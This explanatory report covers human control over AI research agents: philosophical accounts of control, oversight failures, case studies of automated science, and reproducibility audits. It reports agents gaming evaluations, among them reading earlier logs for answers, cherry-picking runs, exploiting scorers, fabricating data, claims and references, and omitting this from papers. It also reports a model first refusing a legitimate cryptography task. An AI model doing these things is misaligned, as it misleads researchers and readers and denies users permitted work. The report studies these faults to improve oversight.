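# Keeping human scientists in meaningful control of research as AI takes on more of it

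## What does it mean for a scientist to control research that AI carries out?

Scientists now hand large parts of their work, sometimes whole studies, to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which propose hypotheses, analyse data, prove theorems and draft papers. Journals, funders and the public still expect the people who sign those papers to explain the work and to correct it when it turns out wrong. Philosophers, psychologists and working scientists have written about how people can keep control of such research. Most of them worry that a person can be formally in charge of a study but understand little of it and have little influence over its outcome.

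### Language models, agents and the stages of a study

Most of these systems run on a language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of writing to predict the next small piece of text from the text before it. Bann, Lowther and colleagues note in *Why can’t epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2026) that prediction at this scale has surprisingly useful side effects, such as the ability to write computer code or summarise research literature.

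An AI research agent is a system built on a language model that plans research steps and carries them out with tools, for example by running code or searching papers, without a person directing each step. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how an agent splits a goal into subtasks, picks tools, writes and runs software, inspects the intermediate output, and changes the plan when it finds an error. King distinguishes these agents from AI assistants, which help with single activities under close human direction, and from self-driving laboratories, where software also selects and runs physical experiments.

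The Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT), which publishers use to record who did what on a paper, already provides a standard list of the stages of a study. *CRediT role descriptors*, from NISO, the standards body that maintains the list, defines fourteen roles. Conceptualization covers the ideas and goals, methodology the design of the method, and investigation the experiments or the collection of evidence. Data curation, software, formal analysis and visualization turn the evidence into results, and validation checks that the results reproduce. Writing has two roles, one for the first draft and one for review and editing. Funding acquisition, resources, project administration and supervision run alongside these stages.

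The list has no role for deciding what the results mean. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) adapt the list to ask which work people can hand to AI, and they add interpretation as a separate phase.

### A drug study done overnight

Suppose a team of epidemiologists has access to the health records of two million patients and suspects a link between a common heartburn drug and kidney disease. On Monday evening the lead researcher types a two-sentence instruction into a research agent and goes home. By Tuesday morning the agent has finished a manuscript, with a literature review, methods, tables and forty references. The manuscript concludes that people taking the drug develop kidney disease 30 percent more often than people not taking it.

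The workflow is real, although the team and its numbers are fictional. *OpenLens AI* (Cheng and Suo, 2025) describes a system that turns a short research idea and hospital data into a formatted manuscript without human intervention. Cheng and Suo ran it on records from intensive care units. Bann and his co-authors used general-purpose models to generate entire epidemiology papers from one plain-language prompt and a simulated dataset, although the papers had incorrect references and left out some results.

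In CRediT terms, the team supplied the conceptualization, the funding and the data. The agent did nearly everything else, and whether anyone does the validation depends on what happens on Tuesday. This is the usual division of labour. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) reviewed current research systems in *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* and found that most leave people to set the goal and judge the output. Only a handful let a scientist step in at any point during the run.

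### Four things "control" can mean

People who ask whether the lead researcher controls this study may mean any of four things. They may be asking whether she chose the question, or whether she understands the result well enough to explain how the analysis arrived at 30 percent and defend it against a critic. They may also be asking whether she answers for errors, which means explaining them, correcting them and bearing the consequences, or whether she could do the work without the agent, given the same records and a few months.

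A researcher can easily have one kind of control over a study without the others. A lead researcher may have picked the question but have no idea why the AI agent dropped every patient with fewer than two blood tests, even though that exclusion alone could have produced the finding. In another case, the agent screens four hundred pairs of drugs and diseases and ranks one pair first, and a statistician on the team reads every line of the code. She understands the result very well but had little part in choosing which pair to study. Heidari and Mohseni point out that no outsider can see whether a human "chose" a hypothesis that an AI had ranked first. They ask for something easier to check: a named researcher who answers for the question, can state reasons for pursuing it, and has real authority to reject the agent's proposal.

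A team can lose the ability to work without AI and not notice. It may understand each of its studies thoroughly and still find, after some years of AI writing manuscripts overnight, that none of its younger members has ever cleaned a set of health records by hand. Having the skill doesn't guarantee control either, because an expert who could have run the analysis herself may be busy and approve the manuscript without reading it.

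Accountability differs from the other kinds of control because other people impose it. A journal's editors will write to the corresponding author whether or not she ever opened the code. A team can lose understanding or skill through neglect but will still be accountable, so an author's signature on a paper is poor evidence that the author had any other kind of control.

### Tracking and tracing

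The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that people must keep such control, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, starting from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work in the philosophy of free will. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, people are responsible for an action if it came from a decision process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of that process, and derive two necessary conditions for control, which they call tracking and tracing.

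Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies shows how tracking can fail. It seemed to work perfectly, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

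The overnight study could go wrong in this way. People with a prescription see doctors more often than people without one. Doctors order blood tests for the patients they see, and those tests reveal many cases of kidney disease. An analysis that ignores this can link the drug to kidney disease even if the drug harms nobody. The team therefore needs to know whether the manuscript would have read differently if the drug were safe. If it would not, the link the agent found reflects how often patients see doctors.

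The team's reasons matter too. These researchers want to know whether patients should stop taking the drug, and they would rather miss a weak effect than frighten people off a treatment they need. Two typed sentences convey very little of that, and the agent may not ask for more. Emami and colleagues gave an agent running on a small OpenAI model a tool for asking its user questions and encouraged the agent to use it. The agent asked one question over ten research tasks. When they instructed it to ask before every action, it asked 92. Ten tasks on a small model are weak evidence about stronger agents, but they show that an agent can have a way to ask people for their reasons and barely use it.

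Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. All of them are conscientious, but none meets both requirements. In the drug study, engineers at the company that sells the agent may know that it handles missing blood tests badly, but not consider themselves responsible for the paper. The lead researcher knows she is responsible for it but assumes that the agent deals with missing data properly.

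None of this requires the lead researcher to watch the agent all night, because responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice, as a drunk driver's does to the decision to drink before driving. The lead researcher was asleep when the agent dropped those patients, but on Monday afternoon she could have tested it on a dataset with a known answer. On this account, designers are also responsible for giving users a system they can inspect without undue difficulty.

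Research can meet both conditions and still be bad science. If a researcher wants a health scare and tells the agent to keep trying analyses until one produces it, the system is responding to her reasons and she fully understands what she is doing. She is therefore in control, even though she is committing misconduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the parallel conclusion about a commander who knowingly orders an unlawful attack.

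The account also leaves out some of what scientists want from control. Tracing requires an understanding of the system and its effects, but not of the particular result, and neither condition requires anyone to still be able to do the study by hand. Heidari and Mohseni do require this, at least of the research community as a whole. They count the ability to carry on without depending on a particular AI system as part of understanding.

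### Why approving every output may control nothing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person approve everything the agent produces is not enough, since someone can be present and free to press the button but lack the information or options to change anything that matters. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that have no real effect, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or intervening in a workplace that ignores the overseer by default. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means of doing so.

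For her approval to count, the lead researcher needs more information than the manuscript contains. When Bann and colleagues tested an agent built for data analysis, one run excluded everyone shorter than 1.2 metres instead of 1 metre, the correct cut-off. A methods section that mentions removing "implausible values" would read the same with either cut-off. To catch an error like this, she needs the code, the logs and a record of the analyses the agent tried and dropped.

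The scientist also needs time to check the work. If a proper check takes three working days and the agent delivers a manuscript every night, manuscripts will arrive faster than she can check them.

Authority is harder to see from outside. A scientist may have the formal right to reject a paper, but if the grant report is due on Friday and her head of department has already announced the finding, rejecting it is barely a real option.

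A scientist also needs the skills to check the AI's work. Heidari and Mohseni observe that a researcher who cannot program cannot faithfully check a simulation, however plausible an AI makes it sound. Overseeing AI instead of doing the work can also erode these skills. Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an irony of industrial automation: it leaves operators with only the rare, high-stakes failures to handle, and they lose the skills they need to handle them.

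Sterz and colleagues divide the requirements differently. Their overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation to act well ("epistemic access"), self-control, and fitting intentions. Self-control includes being able to stay attentive through a dull task. The intentions are easy to forget. An overseer has to want to find the problem, but the lead researcher wants a publication. One test of her approval is whether she would have signed as readily if the agent had reported that the drug protects the kidneys.

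### Who takes the blame

Suppose the paper comes out, thousands of patients stop taking the drug, and six months later another group shows that the link came from the blood tests. On one view, there may be nobody who can justly be blamed. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that the usual rules of responsibility don't fit machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. The manufacturer cannot predict what such a machine will do and the operator does not control it, so no one has enough control to deserve the blame. One of his examples is a Mars vehicle that learns from the terrain it crosses and then drives into a hole.

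Matthias anticipated the reply that a human expert could check each result. He was discussing a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, and he answered that if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. Research teams face a similar problem, because an agent saves them no work if they must redo its every step. Still, the argument looks weaker for a manuscript than for a rover. The team does have experts, checking a study can take much less work than doing one, and a manuscript can't mislead patients until somebody releases it. Matthias thought it unrealistic for society to give up learning machines, but a team can realistically hold back one paper.

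*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on the wrong person. In science, this may be likelier than no one being blamed, because authors answer for a paper by convention. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. The operators had to infer the level and got it wrong, and the headlines reported human error. When Air France Flight 447 lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot disconnected and left a confusing emergency to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automation. They had four minutes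 and twenty seconds before the crash. Elish argues that engineers had spread control across people and machines while responsibility stayed with the pilots.

The lead researcher probably doesn't deserve this kind of sympathy. She chose the agent, skipped the trial run and had as long as she liked before submitting, so most of the blame would be fair. Her junior colleague is in a position much more like the pilots'. The lead researcher asked her on Tuesday to "look it over by noon", and she had no access to the logs and no say over submission. If the retraction notice attributes the error to inadequate checking, it will be referring to the junior colleague's work.

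## How much of a research project can AI carry out today?

The epidemiologists' agent wrote a manuscript from two typed sentences. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with researchers at several universities, can start from even less, a broad theme in machine learning (the study of programs that learn from data). *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps in enough detail to show what the system did and where people stepped in.

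### From a theme to a finished paper

The system first prompts a language model for research ideas, each with a title, an argument for why it is interesting and an experiment plan. The model then searches Semantic Scholar, an online index of scientific papers, and discards any idea that looks too similar to published work.

The experiments run in four stages. The model gets a basic version of the idea working, tunes its settings, carries out the main experiments, and then changes or removes components to find out which matter. In each stage, it writes a plan and a program, then runs the program. If the program crashes, or if a second model flags the charts as unclear or misleading, the system marks the attempt as faulty. It repairs some faulty attempts and refines some good ones, working on several at a time. At the end of the stage, a model picks the most promising attempt as the starting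 point for the next stage. Each attempt is limited to an hour, which rules out any study that needs a long training run.

To write the paper, the model fills in a conference template section by section from its notes and charts. It runs up to 20 rounds of searches for papers to cite and writes down a reason for each citation.

The last step, peer review, is also automated. A model writes five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and then acts as a senior editor and decides whether to accept the paper. Lu and colleagues tested this Automated Reviewer on real submissions from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. It scored 66 percent on a measure that averages its success on accepted and on rejected papers. Human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment also scored 66 percent, and Lu and colleagues call the two comparable.

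The two kinds of reviewer make opposite mistakes, though. The Automated Reviewer would have accepted 52 percent of the papers that the conference rejected, while the human reviewers accepted 17 percent of them and erred mostly by rejecting papers that deserved a place. This leniency makes the Automated Reviewer a poor final check on a system that can keep writing papers as long as someone pays for the computing.

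### The workshop test

Lu and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers for human review, with the organisers' consent, at a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They gave the system the workshop's theme, which was the limits of deep learning, including ideas that had failed to work. The researchers picked the most promising outputs at every stage. They chose the three papers from the finished manuscripts by checking whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and did what the idea required, and whether the formatting was right. Nobody edited the text or the code.

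Three of the 43 papers under review at a workshop came from an AI system. The reviewers knew that some of the papers did, but not which ones. They gave one of the three, which reported a negative result, scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the paper, but the researchers withdrew it, as they had agreed to do before the test began.

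An AI system wrote a paper that experts, judging blind, rated good enough for a modest venue, a workshop that accepted 70 percent of submissions. The main conference accepted 32 percent, and the team's own researchers thought none of the three papers good enough for it. The test is weak evidence of how often the system succeeds, because people had already thrown out the weaker attempts. Lu and colleagues reply that the filtering only saved money, since the same papers would have appeared anyway among a larger number. That's true, but somebody would still have had to find them. People also checked that the code did what the paper claimed, which is a large part of a responsible author's job.

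Other groups have had similar results. Three of four papers by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute, passed double-blind review at an AI conference, though the amount of human input varied from paper to paper (Undark, *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*).

This evidence is old by the standards of the field. Lu and colleagues' version of The AI Scientist runs on models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. When they tried different models in the system, newer ones wrote papers that scored higher, though the scores came from the lenient Automated Reviewer. The workshop result is best read as the minimum that such systems can do in late 2026. The weaknesses that Lu and colleagues list, such as naive ideas, faulty code and inaccurate citations, may also have shrunk.

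### Hypotheses that compete in a tournament

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist covers less of a project. A scientist gives it a research goal, and it returns ranked hypotheses and a research proposal. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes how several agents running on the company's Gemini model divide the work. One proposes hypotheses from the literature, and another groups similar ones to keep the search broad. A reviewing agent assesses each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty. The system then runs a tournament of simulated debates between pairs of hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as chess players do, which rises with every win, and by more when the opponent was strong. Another agent combines and rewrites the top-rated hypotheses and returns them to the tournament.

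A hypothesis with a high rating tends to win debates judged by a language model, but it may still be false. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, tested some of Co-Scientist's proposals in the laboratory. The team asked the system how changes in the chemical marks that regulate genes might contribute to liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. It proposed three drug targets, and Gary Peltz, the Stanford geneticist whose laboratory ran the study, chose two more from the literature. The team tried drugs against all five on miniature liver tissues, grown from human cells, in which they had induced scarring. Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's targets blocked the scarring without poisoning the cells. The drug against its third target failed and was toxic, and the drugs against Peltz's two targets did not work.

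Two hits against none is weak evidence that Co-Scientist chose better targets. If two of the five targets were going to work, a random selection of three would include both 30 percent of the time. Several of the study's authors also work for Google. The drugs matter more than the comparison. Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, cut the scarring signal's changes to DNA packaging by 91 percent. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that only a handful of papers had linked one of the two successful picks to the disease. A system with broad coverage of the literature should be good at finding such a drug.

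No patient has yet benefited from this work. Co-Scientist also proposed treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells. These showed promise in cell lines but still need preclinical and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The same release describes Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse that also analyses the experimental data and suggests follow-up studies. Robin proposed treating a common cause of blindness with a drug that nobody had suggested for that disease before. Both groups tested fairly simple hypotheses, of the form "this drug will work for that", according to Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026).

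### Connecting a language model to a laboratory

People carried out Co-Scientist's experiments, but robots can do this too, and did so long before language models. King traces the idea to Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s and was the first machine to discover something new by choosing and running its own experiments. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have since added language models to Adam's successor, Eve. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that Eve can now identify questions about yeast, recommend experiments and evaluate the outcomes.

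OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published the most detailed account of such a link. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a laboratory that runs on software commands. They asked it to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins outside living cells, a process that mixes cell extract and DNA with chemicals chosen from dozens of options. GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 small wells, and a program checked that each design was complete and that the laboratory's robots could physically carry it out. The robots mixed the ingredients, let them react and measured the protein. GPT-5 then interpreted the results and designed the next experiments.

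Over six rounds in six months, GPT-5 designed 480 plates with 29,527 different mixtures. The best mixture made a standard test protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the previous record, and the yield rose by 27 percent. Only two plates had basic design flaws. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the required amount of a buffer to make room for other chemicals. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in every well.

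People did a lot of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols and loaded the materials. When GPT-5 noted in its laboratory notebook that identical mixtures were giving very different yields, staff changed the stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately. They also bought chemicals that GPT-5 had asked for. Before the round with the biggest jump in performance, they improved the cell extract and the DNA, and at about the same time they gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that held the previous record. Nobody can therefore say how much of the jump came from GPT-5's reasoning. The mixtures may also work less well for other proteins. When the team tried one of the best on twelve others, only six came out in amounts large enough to see in a standard test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges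 that the work needed human oversight for improving protocols and handling materials.

Google's own system, from October 2026, leaves people a similar role. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes agents that design molecules, run a liquid-handling robot, read the results and revise the design. The software checks each instruction against an up-to-date virtual copy of the workbench to catch problems such as a collision or a pipette drawing air. In one experiment the system identified a molecule as an improvement, but a comparison with controls showed that it did not really recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still review the molecular sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot.

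### Finding laws that nobody has written down

Finding a new use for a drug or a cheaper recipe doesn't show whether a model can discover a rule that was in none of its training data. In June 2026, ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, tested this in five simulated worlds, each with about five invented laws of nature that don't hold on Earth (*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, 2026). ARIA's system, Albert, is a loop of agents. One takes baseline measurements, then a "Theorist" proposes hypotheses, a "Director" picks one to test, and a "Technician" runs the experiment on simulated instruments. The loop continues until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

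The results depended heavily on the world and the model. In the cause-and-effect world, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed one. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. Neither found more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics, and each of those worlds had rules that no model found. Still, scores had risen sharply over the previous six months.

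ARIA scored the models generously. It ran each one three times in each world, kept only the best run, and took off no points for wrong rules. An agent could get full marks for a theory with five true rules and five false ones. A scientist who had to put her name to that theory would need to know which rules were false.

In the early runs, agents that could see the logs of earlier attempts sometimes looked there for the answers instead of doing experiments. ARIA considers this perfectly rational, and it is rational for an agent whose task is to find the rules. But it bears on control, because ARIA wanted to know whether the agents could discover the rules by experiment, and nothing in the set-up made them act on that aim. ARIA solved the problem by sealing off the logs.

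### One researcher and sixty hours

The strongest results of 2026 came from problems where a computer can check much of the work. These include problems in mathematics, where language models have settled several open questions, and in cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found a new attack on HAWK. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is authentic. It was designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard, and had survived two years of expert review. The model found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

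Several copies of the model worked together. One found the key idea, a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK, but dismissed it as unworkable. Another found a way to exploit it. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Breaking the smallest version takes about 67 million times less work than cryptographers had expected, though larger keys remain impractical to break. PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published.

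The one researcher involved knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. HAWK is therefore a clear case of a person directing research that they probably could not have done themselves. They could trust the result because anyone can run the attack and watch it recover a key.

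In Anthropic's other main result, Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. The model developed the attack in about a week, but the attack is far too slow to run, so two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was correct. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) predicts the same problem across science and calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for research funders.

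The AES work would also have produced no result without a few short messages from a researcher, who supplied almost none of the cryptography. At first the model refused to try, on the grounds that nobody could improve on existing attacks, and the researcher told it to look for new ideas anyway. When it later proposed switching to a different cipher, the researcher said no.

### What AI companies report about their own research

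AI companies probably use research agents more than anyone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, and that in June 2026 its agents were still doing less work than its people. This measures effort, and a day of agent work may be worth much less than a day of a researcher's.

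At Google, AI generates 75 percent of new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. At that point, the company saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. By late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

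The figures from Google and its laboratory are compatible, because one measures who wrote the code and the other measures whether a person was involved in the change. But "steer or contribute" covers a wide range, and the 88 percent may include both an engineer who rethinks the whole change and one who types a one-sentence instruction.

### Who does what at each stage

The table sets out the division of labour in these projects. No single system does everything in the middle column.

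| Stage | What people hand to AI | What people still decide or do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Proposing specific topics within a theme | Set the theme or target, and hold the system to it when it wants to switch (AES) |
| Literature search | Finding papers, screening out old ideas, choosing citations | Supply key papers that the system lacks (Ginkgo) |
| Hypotheses | Generating, criticising and ranking them | Narrow the field and choose which hypotheses to test (Co-Scientist) |
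| Experimental design | Choosing conditions and planning each round | Set the budget, the controls and the limits of what the system may try (Ginkgo) |
| Computer experiments | Writing, running and repairing code | Check that the code does what the paper claims (The AI Scientist) |
| Laboratory experiments | Directing robots that mix, incubate and measure | Write or check protocols, prepare materials, supervise the robots (Ginkgo, Google) |
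| Analysis and interpretation | Analysing data, explaining results, revising the hypothesis | Judge whether the explanation is plausible and what further tests it needs (Ginkgo) |
| Writing | Drafting the entire manuscript | Choose which manuscripts are worth submitting (The AI Scientist) |
| Checking | Reviewing drafts, running demonstrations of a result | Confirm results that no program can test, which may take weeks (AES) |
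| Publication | Very little | Decide whether to submit, disclose or withdraw, and answer for the result |

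## Can AI-produced findings be traced to evidence and reproduced?

People who confirm a result and take responsibility for it need something to check it against. Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data and code. For the overnight drug study, they could rerun the agent's code on the same two million health records and see whether it still gives 30 percent. Replication means getting a consistent result from new data or a new experiment, such as a study of another country's records. An evidence chain is a recorded link from a claim in a paper to the source, log or code that supports it. With one, the lead researcher could trace the "30 percent" in the paper to the line of output it came from.

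A finding can pass all three tests and still be false. In the drug study, what looked like harm from the drug was an effect of extra blood tests, and rerunning the code will reproduce that mistake every time. Doctors in other countries also test the patients they see, so an analysis of another country's records may well replicate it. Reproducibility is therefore only a minimum standard, and many AI-produced papers don't meet it.

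### Faults that nobody intends

In machine learning, a program learns from training data, and researchers compare versions of it on validation data. They keep separate test data for one final measurement. If test data leaks into the earlier steps, the score partly reflects examples the program has already seen. Researchers can also inflate a score by choosing an easy benchmark (a standard set of problems for comparing methods), choosing a measure that favors their program, or reporting only the best of many runs.

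The best of many runs can be more misleading than people expect. Suppose the heartburn drug harms nobody, and each analysis has a 5 percent chance of showing a "significant" link by luck. Twenty independent analyses then have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one such link. An agent can quickly run all twenty and report only the one that found a link.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of Sakana AI's The AI Scientist, for these faults. They invented a task that could not have been in any model's training data, which was to find the hidden rule that accepts some sequences of coloured shapes and rejects others. They then built in an opportunity for each fault.

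In the benchmark test, the researchers asked the systems to choose four of 20 datasets, which had meaningless names and were listed with the best previous score on each. A high score indicated an easy dataset. The AI Scientist made 47 percent of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18 percent when the scores were hidden. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy datasets. In 82 percent of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list.

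To detect leaks, the researchers put wrong labels on 20 or 30 percent of the test data, so that a program that didn't peek at the data could score only about 80 or 70 percent on it. Neither system peeked. But The AI Scientist scored above these limits in 5 of 20 runs, three times with a perfect score, after using only part of the data or making up a dataset. Some of the resulting papers did not mention this.

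Luo and colleagues also gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted the test data so that results looked worse on one of them. They found no sign that either system chose the measure that made its results look better. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist sometimes replaced both with measures that nobody had asked for.

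The most serious fault was in choosing which result to report. The researchers took sets of five finished experiments and swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it 49 percent of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1 to 10 percent.

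Nobody had told either system to cheat, but both were built so that the component that picks the winner can see the test scores. Newer models would probably choose benchmarks more sensibly than these two systems did, but that component would still be able to see the scores.

### What the logs reveal

Luo and colleagues then had a language model audit research projects. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, and inserted some of the faults by hand. The auditor was right 51 percent of the time when it saw only the paper, no better than chance, and 74 percent when it also saw the logs and code. The added material raised the share of faults it caught from 47 to 78 percent and lowered the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged from 44 to 30 percent.

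A journal could not rely on this auditor. If 10 of every 100 submissions had a particular fault, it would catch about 8 of those 10 and wrongly flag 27 of the other 90. It ran on a small Google model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better. But if a paper reports only the successful run, no auditor can count the failed ones from the paper alone, so Luo and colleagues want journals to require logs and code for AI-generated research.

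AI reviewers can miss outright fabrication too. *VeriLoop* (2026) cites an audit, FABSCORE, that classed 21.2 percent of the claims in a set of AI-generated papers as fabricated. AI reviewers had overlooked 86.2 percent of the claims it flagged.

### Kosmos and the one statement in five

Kosmos, a research agent from the San Francisco company Edison Scientific, writes reports in which every statement cites either a publication or the file of code behind it. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Kosmos*. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective, and Kosmos works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks, which analyse the data or search the literature, and adds the results to a shared record that it uses to plan the next cycle. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

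The team took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and asked scientists to check each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited. The scientists found 79.4 percent of the statements accurate. The rate was 85.5 percent for data analysis, 82.1 percent for claims from the literature, and 57.9 percent for interpretations that combined the two. The last figure matches 11 correct statements out of 19, a sample so small that the true rate could be below 40 percent or above 75. But the low rate is consistent with the evaluators' observation that Kosmos tends to claim too much.

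A conclusion usually depends on several statements all being true. If it depends on five, and each independently has a 79.4 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.794⁵, or about 32 percent. If the five are two data analyses, two claims from the literature and one interpretation, the chance is about 29 percent.

Statements in the same report are not independent, because they share data and earlier steps. If Kosmos misreads a column at the start, every analysis that uses the column may be wrong. When errors cluster like this, some reports contain many and others none, so the chance that all five statements are correct is higher than the 32 percent that assumes independence. It would be 79.4 percent if the five were always right or wrong together.

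A Kosmos report has three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each. At this error rate, a reader should expect an average of about five false claims per discovery, whether or not the errors are independent. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably find the false claims.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, independently compared three of Kosmos's hypotheses about radiation biology with chance. Kosmos had proposed that the activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation. The data covered only four types of cell, and 76 percent of random five-gene sets correlated with the response at least as strongly. Another hypothesis named two genes. One did no better than chance, but the other, CDO1, beat more than 99 percent of random genes. The third hypothesis, a 12-gene score for predicting whether prostate cancer returns,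 had mixed results. In each case, a link to the code would have led a reader to a real analysis, but the reader would still have had to think of comparing the result with random genes.

These results are from the 2025 version of Kosmos. Edison Scientific has since rebuilt it as a persistent code-writing agent that can take feedback from scientists while it works.

### Google's Chain-of-Evidence

Researchers at Google have turned the evidence chain into a standard for papers called Chain-of-Evidence, which Meng and Pfister announced in July in *Science One Framework* (2026). Every claim must have a recorded link to its evidence, and the evidence must support the claim. The researchers also built a research agent that creates the links as it works. The technical paper, *ScientistOne* (Meng, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), uses an earlier name for the agent.

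ScientistOne takes its references from a scholarly database instead of a model's memory and reads up to 100 papers in full. When it plans a manuscript, it tags each factual claim with a log line, score or reference. A separate component then checks the draft against the tags, and the system rewrites or removes claims that go beyond their evidence.

The researchers also wrote an audit that works on any system's papers. It makes four checks:

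- **Scores:** it runs the submitted code again and compares the score with the one in the paper.
- **Rules:** language models look for code that exploits the scoring program instead of solving the problem.
- **References:** it looks up every reference in scholarly databases.
- **Methods:** language models compare the paper's description of the method with the code.

Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five systems. Four of the systems were The AI Scientist, AutoResearchClaw, DeepScientist and AI-Researcher. All five used the same Gemini model and worked on the same five computing problems, such as cutting the cost of moving data between cloud providers. The score check leaves out one problem because its scores depend on the hardware, so it covers only 12 papers per system.

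| System | Scores that matched | Papers that broke the rules | Invented references | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

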